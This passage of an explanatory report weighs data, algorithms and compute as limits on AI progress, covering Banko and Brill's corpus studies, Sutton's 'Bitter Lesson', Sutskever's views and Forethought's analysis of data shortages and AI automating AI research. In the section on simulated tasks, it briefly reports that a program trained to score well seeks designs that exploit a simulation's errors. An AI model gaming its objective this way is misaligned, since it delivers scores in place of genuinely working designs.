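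The result also depends heavily on the exponent. Halving the error would take only 4 times as much data if the exponent were 0.5 instead of 0.3, and about 1,000 times as much if it were 0.1.

### The case for more data

Michele Banko and Eric Brill wanted to build a better grammar checker at Microsoft and had a fixed amount of time to do it. Before trying new algorithms or features, they looked at what existing methods could do with much more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they trained four algorithms to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". They used up to a billion words of training text, while earlier work on this task had used at most a million, and they tested on newspaper articles from a source not in the training text.

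Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the text grew tenfold, and the rise continued to a billion words. None of the algorithms was close to its limit at a million words. Banko and Brill's companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reports that the worst of five algorithms did better with about 20 million words than the best did with one million.

The ranking of the algorithms also changed. The simplest one only counted which word had appeared most often between the same two neighbours. It was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Researchers who compared algorithms on the usual small collection could therefore have chosen one that would fall behind with more text.

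The data were nearly free, because any well-edited text already contains the right word. Banko and Brill also estimated the price of labelling each word's part of speech, a task that needs people. In their estimate, a program first labels the words with 95 per cent accuracy, and a person then takes 5 seconds to confirm a correct label and 15 seconds to fix a wrong one. That averages 5.5 seconds a word, or about $15 million for a billion words at $10 an hour. If software could identify exactly which labels were wrong, the price would fall to about $2 million. If each correction also fixed nine similar errors, it would fall to about $200,000. These assumptions are optimistic, but the estimates show that a better algorithm can make data cheaper as well as use them better.

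More text could not have fixed every error. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the mistakes that one algorithm still made after training on a billion words. In 57 per cent, the context contained an informative word that the training text lacked, so more text might have helped. In 42 per cent, the nearby words that the algorithm used were not enough to determine the answer. The remaining 1 per cent were mistakes in the test text.

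A floor like this sharply increases the amount of data needed to reduce errors. No amount of additional text would remove 43 of every 100 remaining errors, so halving the total means cutting the other 57 to 7. If those 57 fell as the 0.3 power of the data, as in the archive example, that would take about 1,000 times as much text, compared with 10 times as much without the floor. Letting the algorithm use the whole sentence could take far fewer resources.

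Banko and Brill also tried to avoid paying for labels by having a program label new text. They trained ten classifiers on a million correctly labelled words and added only the new examples on which all ten agreed. The table gives the resulting accuracy for two pairs of words.

| Training text | then / than | among / between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words, correctly labelled | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| plus 10 million, machine-labelled | 96.2% | 83.4% |
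| plus 100 million, machine-labelled | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| plus 500 million, machine-labelled | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| 1 billion words, correctly labelled | 98.8% | 90.2% |

The machine-labelled text helped a little at first and then did harm, probably because examples that every classifier agrees on are not typical. Correctly labelled text helped far more than the same amount of text labelled by the program.

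Eight years later, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira gave the best-known statement of the data-side view in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They observed that machine translation and speech recognition had advanced further than seemingly easier tasks such as marking parts of speech. People translate documents and write captions every day for their own purposes, so huge numbers of examples already exist, whereas nobody marks parts of speech except to train a program. They advised looking for data that people already produce for other reasons, and claimed that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less.

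Part of this advice is outdated. Halevy and colleagues preferred large tables of memorised phrases and word counts to abstract representations, which they considered hard to learn. Neural networks that learn abstract representations have since replaced those tables in translation. They depend on the same kind of web text but use it to produce much better translations.

AI researcher Jack Morris takes the data-side view further in his 2025 Freethink essay *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He links each of four breakthroughs to a source of data that researchers had not used at scale before.

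| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep networks for images (2012) | ImageNet's labelled photographs |
| Transformers and language models (from 2017) | Text from the web |
| Training on human preferences (2022) | People's judgements of a model's answers |
| Reasoning models (2024) | Programs that check answers, such as compilers |

Morris argues that the methods behind all four existed in some form by the 1990s, and that other architectures might have done as well as the ones that became famous. As evidence, he cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting an alternative to the transformer until it performed about as well on the same data. He infers that any dataset limits how much a model can learn from it.

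Such a limit exists in principle, but equal scores from two architectures do not show that either has reached it. The history also supports the case for algorithms more than Morris allows. The teams that competed against AlexNet in 2012 had the same labelled photographs and did much worse. Morris himself says that transformers "unlocked" web text, which suggests the text alone would not have been enough.

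*Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks* interprets the same history differently. In the 2000s, engineers designed a model's features by hand, and the quality of those features limited the results. In the 2010s, networks learned their own features, and the supply of human labels became the limit. In the 2020s, models learned to predict raw text, which needs no labels. On this account, researchers overcame each limit by finding a method that didn't need the scarce input, while most of the field was trying to produce more of it.

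Three cases is a small sample, and ImageNet is a counterexample, since its makers advanced the field by increasing the supply of labels. But the essay identifies a weakness in any price comparison. The archive can compare the cost of more lines only with the cost of an algorithm that engineers already know how to build, because it cannot price an idea nobody has had.

### The case for better learning

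Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, thinks the field now lacks such ideas. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career.

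Sutskever accepts that evolution gives people an advantage over machines in vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but only because she could already recognise cars when she was five. Mathematics and programming, however, are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, he argues, they probably have a better general method of learning.

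The argument gives a reason to think that a better algorithm is possible, which a comparison on digits could not do. It doesn't show that researchers can find one with reasonable effort. Sutskever says he has ideas about the missing principle but declines to describe them, and he acknowledges that neurons may do more computation than people assume. Mathematics may also draw on older abilities, such as spatial reasoning and language, so evolution may have helped people do mathematics even though mathematical skill itself did not evolve.

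People disagree about how much evolution could have contributed. In the discussion under *A Data limited future* (Hobson, 2022), one commenter compared evolution to millions of years of training, with each human life as a short final stage. Others replied that everything inherited has to fit into a single cell, and that few genes are needed to specify the brain. But a short specification can still describe a very good learning algorithm.

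Sutskever also separates the compute needed to discover an idea from the compute needed to build the best system. AlexNet used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. He says compute was the bottleneck in the 1990s, when researchers had good ideas but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly. He calls 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling", when companies could count on improving their systems by adding data and compute to a known recipe. Since text is finite and computers are now large, he expects ideas to matter more again.

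### Computing power and the knowledge in the data

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues for the importance of computing power. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes, in a passage quoted by Michael Nielsen, that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Computing then becomes much cheaper, and a more general method based on search or learning overtakes their program.

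The essay's first example is chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. Nielsen points out that it also evaluated positions using about 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge, such as how much a rook gains when the pawn in front of it can capture. AlphaZero later learned chess from the rules alone, but Nielsen guesses that its method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. He objects that the essay's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so the essay does not tell a researcher what to do next.

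The objection affects the price comparison. Even if compute will be a thousand times cheaper in 15 years, building in knowledge may still be right for someone who needs results in three years. Nielsen also cites physicists and AI researchers who find that some scientific problems are nearly hopeless for a general network unless the problem's symmetries are built into it. AlphaFold 2's triangle-based layers are a similar case.

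Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, asks whose knowledge Sutton's essay is about. Designers build little linguistics into language models, but the models learn from text, which consists of human knowledge. A chess program can generate as many games as its computers allow, choose which positions to learn from, and use the rules to determine who won, but no computer can generate a true account of last year's events unless a person has recorded them. Sutton accepted part of this in September 2025, when he said that language models are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

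Rogers adds that common patterns in language make up most of any large sample, while many rare ones are missing, and nobody knows exactly which. For example, text written by a model can teach another model the form of a summary but cannot supply new facts to summarise. Rogers therefore expects progress in language to need better human contributions as well as better models, and wants contributors to be credited. The argument is strongest for facts about a changing world and weaker for mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a compiler can check whether something new is correct.

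### Tasks and access to the setting of use

Sutton now places the limit elsewhere too. In *The Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, write that the knowledge models can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). They argue that new theorems and inventions cannot be in the existing record, so systems will have to learn from the results of their own actions. The scarce input would then be access to settings where systems can act and observe the results.

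When a company lets a customer-service program learn by trial and error, its customers suffer from the errors, as Rogers points out, whereas an error in a game only wastes a little computing time.

Another 2025 essay, Shunyu Yao's *The Second Half*, also focuses on tasks rather than methods. Yao, who helped develop some of OpenAI's agents, argues that reinforcement learning has started to work on so many problems that choosing what to train for now matters more than how to train. He thinks models that win medals in mathematics have changed the economy so little because tests differ from work. In a typical test, a program works alone on hundreds of unrelated tasks, whereas an employee can ask questions and gets better at a job by doing related tasks one after another.

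In this report's terms, Yao blames a mismatch between the tests and the deployment context. If he is right, a field can make fast progress on its benchmarks while its real bottleneck remains, because nobody measures it. Fixing the tests changes which improvements researchers look for, even though it does not directly improve any model.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

If the cost of progress determines what holds back a field, it would help to know how much each input has contributed so far. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated this from more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023, each measuring how well a model predicted standard collections of English text. They fitted a formula in which a model's error depends on its size, its amount of training data and the year. They measured algorithmic progress as the effect of the year after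 accounting for size and data.

One estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. That means needing about 2.8 times less compute each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3 times less. Even so, growth in compute contributed more to the improvement over the period than better algorithms did.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind these gains, which they estimate at a factor of 22,000 over the same years. They trained small models with and without important innovations and could explain a factor of less than 10. Other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of 10, which apparently left most of the estimated progress unexplained.

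"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" accounts for much of the gain in training efficiency with experiments on models of several sizes. Replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one step at a time, with the transformer saved more compute the larger the model was. By extrapolating this result to large models, the paper accounts for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from that replacement.

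A simplified example shows how the same change can produce such different gains. Suppose that the old algorithm's error falls as the 0.05 power of compute and the new one's as the 0.06 power, and that they are equal at some small amount of compute. If the new algorithm uses 1,000 times that amount, the old one needs about 4 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same error. If the new algorithm uses a billion times that amount, the old one needs about 63 times as much. Someone who tests the change on small models will therefore consider it minor, while someone who compares the largest models of two different years will consider it revolutionary. The gain depends on both the algorithm and the amount of compute, so no single rate of algorithmic progress applies at every scale.

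The year in the formula also includes the effect of anything else that improved over time. Suppose two companies use the same architecture and training procedure, but one removes duplicates and junk from the web pages it trains on and reaches the same score with half the compute. Under a formula that counts words but ignores their quality, algorithms will appear to have become twice as efficient. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers it quite plausible that a large fraction of the measured gains comes from better data. To find out, someone would have to train old and new architectures on both old and new collections, at several scales, and fill in the same table of four combinations as for the digit reader.

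These estimates also measure compute, not sample efficiency. A new method can save compute by using a smaller model or doing each calculation more efficiently, and still need just as many words of training text. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved. A halving time of 8 months for compute is therefore weak evidence of how soon a better algorithm could make up for scarce data.

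### Whether a shortage of data could stop AI research

Forethought examines whether a lack of data would prevent an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and each generation helps to produce the next one faster. It distinguishes three kinds of shortage. A shortage of quantity means too few examples of a kind the developer already has, such as encyclopaedia articles. A shortage of quality means the examples show a skill performed badly, or the exercises are too easy. A shortage of coverage means examples of a skill are missing, as when a collection holds finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them.

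Forethought thinks all three could significantly delay the point at which AI can automate its own research. The limited supply of text already reduces the gains from training larger models on more of it. Code is plentiful, but there are few records of how good researchers choose what to work on. Developers may have to record researchers' screens or build exercises for many separate parts of the job.

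Forethought expects the quantity of data to matter little once AI research is automated, because better software achieves the same ability with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. This reasoning is open to challenge because it uses past software progress as evidence that models will need less data, although the measurements of that progress concern compute, and Forethought itself is unsure about sample efficiency.

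Coverage would still be a problem. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs people wrote over years, not just from the paper that introduced it. When an AI system invents something equally important, no such material will exist, so the next model may learn the new method less well than the old one. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". Developers could have models write the missing material, but that uses compute, and models often learn less from such text than from text written by people.

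Data quality would become a problem once AI systems reach the level of the best human experts. Until then, developers can improve their data by discarding bad examples or paying experts to produce good ones. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Beyond that level, no human can supply better examples, so AI systems have to construct them. Forethought thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

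The conclusion that data would slow progress without stopping its acceleration assumes that the lack of human data delays every advance by the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and each is still faster than the one before. But if the first took 1.5 times as long, the second 2.25 times and the third 3.4 times, all three would take about 18 months and progress would no longer accelerate.

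Forethought argues that the handicap should be about equal at every stage, because no stage has human examples to draw on. That is reasonable for work that a program can check, such as making code run faster, but less certain for choosing research directions, where results may take longer to judge as the questions become harder. Forethought also accepts that compute could stop the acceleration. If many algorithmic advances help only at larger scales, as the transformer did, they will come more slowly when compute grows slowly.

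### Trained networks and learning algorithms

The analysis then covers how AI would spread from research to other jobs, for which it would at first lack data. Its central claim is that trained networks transfer badly between subjects while learning algorithms transfer well. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn either game. Engineers developed the transformer for text and then used it for images, sound and robots. The human brain evolved when people lived by hunting, yet it can learn string theory. A sample-efficient algorithm developed on digital tasks should therefore work on most other tasks.

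The distinction is sound, but the examples support different conclusions. AlphaZero and the transformer show that one algorithm can learn many subjects when it has plenty of data from each. AlphaZero, for example, could play as many games as it needed. But with only a few thousand digits, Karpathy's small transformer did worse than a convolutional network. The argument requires an algorithm that stays sample-efficient in a new subject, and of these examples only the human brain does. Forethought adds that companies, unlike evolution, can test for transfer on successive sets of digital tasks before trying the algorithm on physical work.

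Simulated tasks can mislead a search for better designs. When a commenter suggested training on simulated physics and fusion reactors, Hobson replied that a human engineer tries to stay where the simulation is accurate, while a program trained to score well looks for designs that exploit the simulation's errors. Training on many different simulations would reduce this problem, but any errors they all share would remain.

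The remaining data would come from people at work. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI company would have more than 300 years of experience to train on. Many firms would refuse because their private data set them apart from competitors. Forethought expects AI companies could pay firms more than the data are worth to them, or train a separate system for each firm and withhold it from rivals. It guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the research explosion, but acknowledges that employees, laws or caution could delay this. Recordings also show only what people chose to do. Options that nobody tried or wrote down would be missing, like the drug companies' unpublished failures.

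### How far reinforcement learning carries over

Much of the disagreement over general progress is about how far reinforcement learning helps beyond the tasks used in training. Yao wrote in 2025 that it "finally generalizes", while in September 2026 Forethought still described its generalisation as fairly limited. Yao's claim is about the learning algorithm, and his evidence is that a single recipe works for software, creative writing, mathematics and using a computer. Forethought and Sutskever are talking about whether practice in one of these areas makes the trained model better at another. Both claims can be true, and if they are, every new skill will need its own training tasks.

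AI companies' behaviour suggests that they often need task-specific training exercises. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel describes a supply chain of firms that build such exercises to teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argues that this work will be pointless if models soon learn on the job as people do. A company might still build the exercises as a temporary measure, so its spending shows what it needs now rather than what it expects later.

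The question is hard to settle by argument, as Hobson's 2022 forecast shows. He expected that for a long time AI would be able to do anything for which there was a lot of data and little else, because most of the good text was already in use. Reinforcement learning with automatic checking then provided another source of data, and according to Forethought it sustained the overall pace of progress in 2025 despite the shortage of text. Hobson also wrote that people would remain more data-efficient than AI until someone found a much better algorithm, and Sutskever was still complaining about the same gap three years later.

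A direct test would resemble DomainBed. Researchers would leave out whole kinds of work, such as accounting or laboratory planning, train a model by reinforcement learning on 10, 100 and 1,000 other kinds of task, and measure its improvement on the omitted work each time. If that improvement grew steadily, developers could stop building exercises for every job, and task coverage would become less of a constraint. If the model improved only on the tasks it had practised, developers would have to either build exercises for each skill or look for a better algorithm. Someone outside the company would have to pick the omitted tasks after training because, as Sutskever told Patel, developers tend to take ideas for training exercises from the tests they want to pass.
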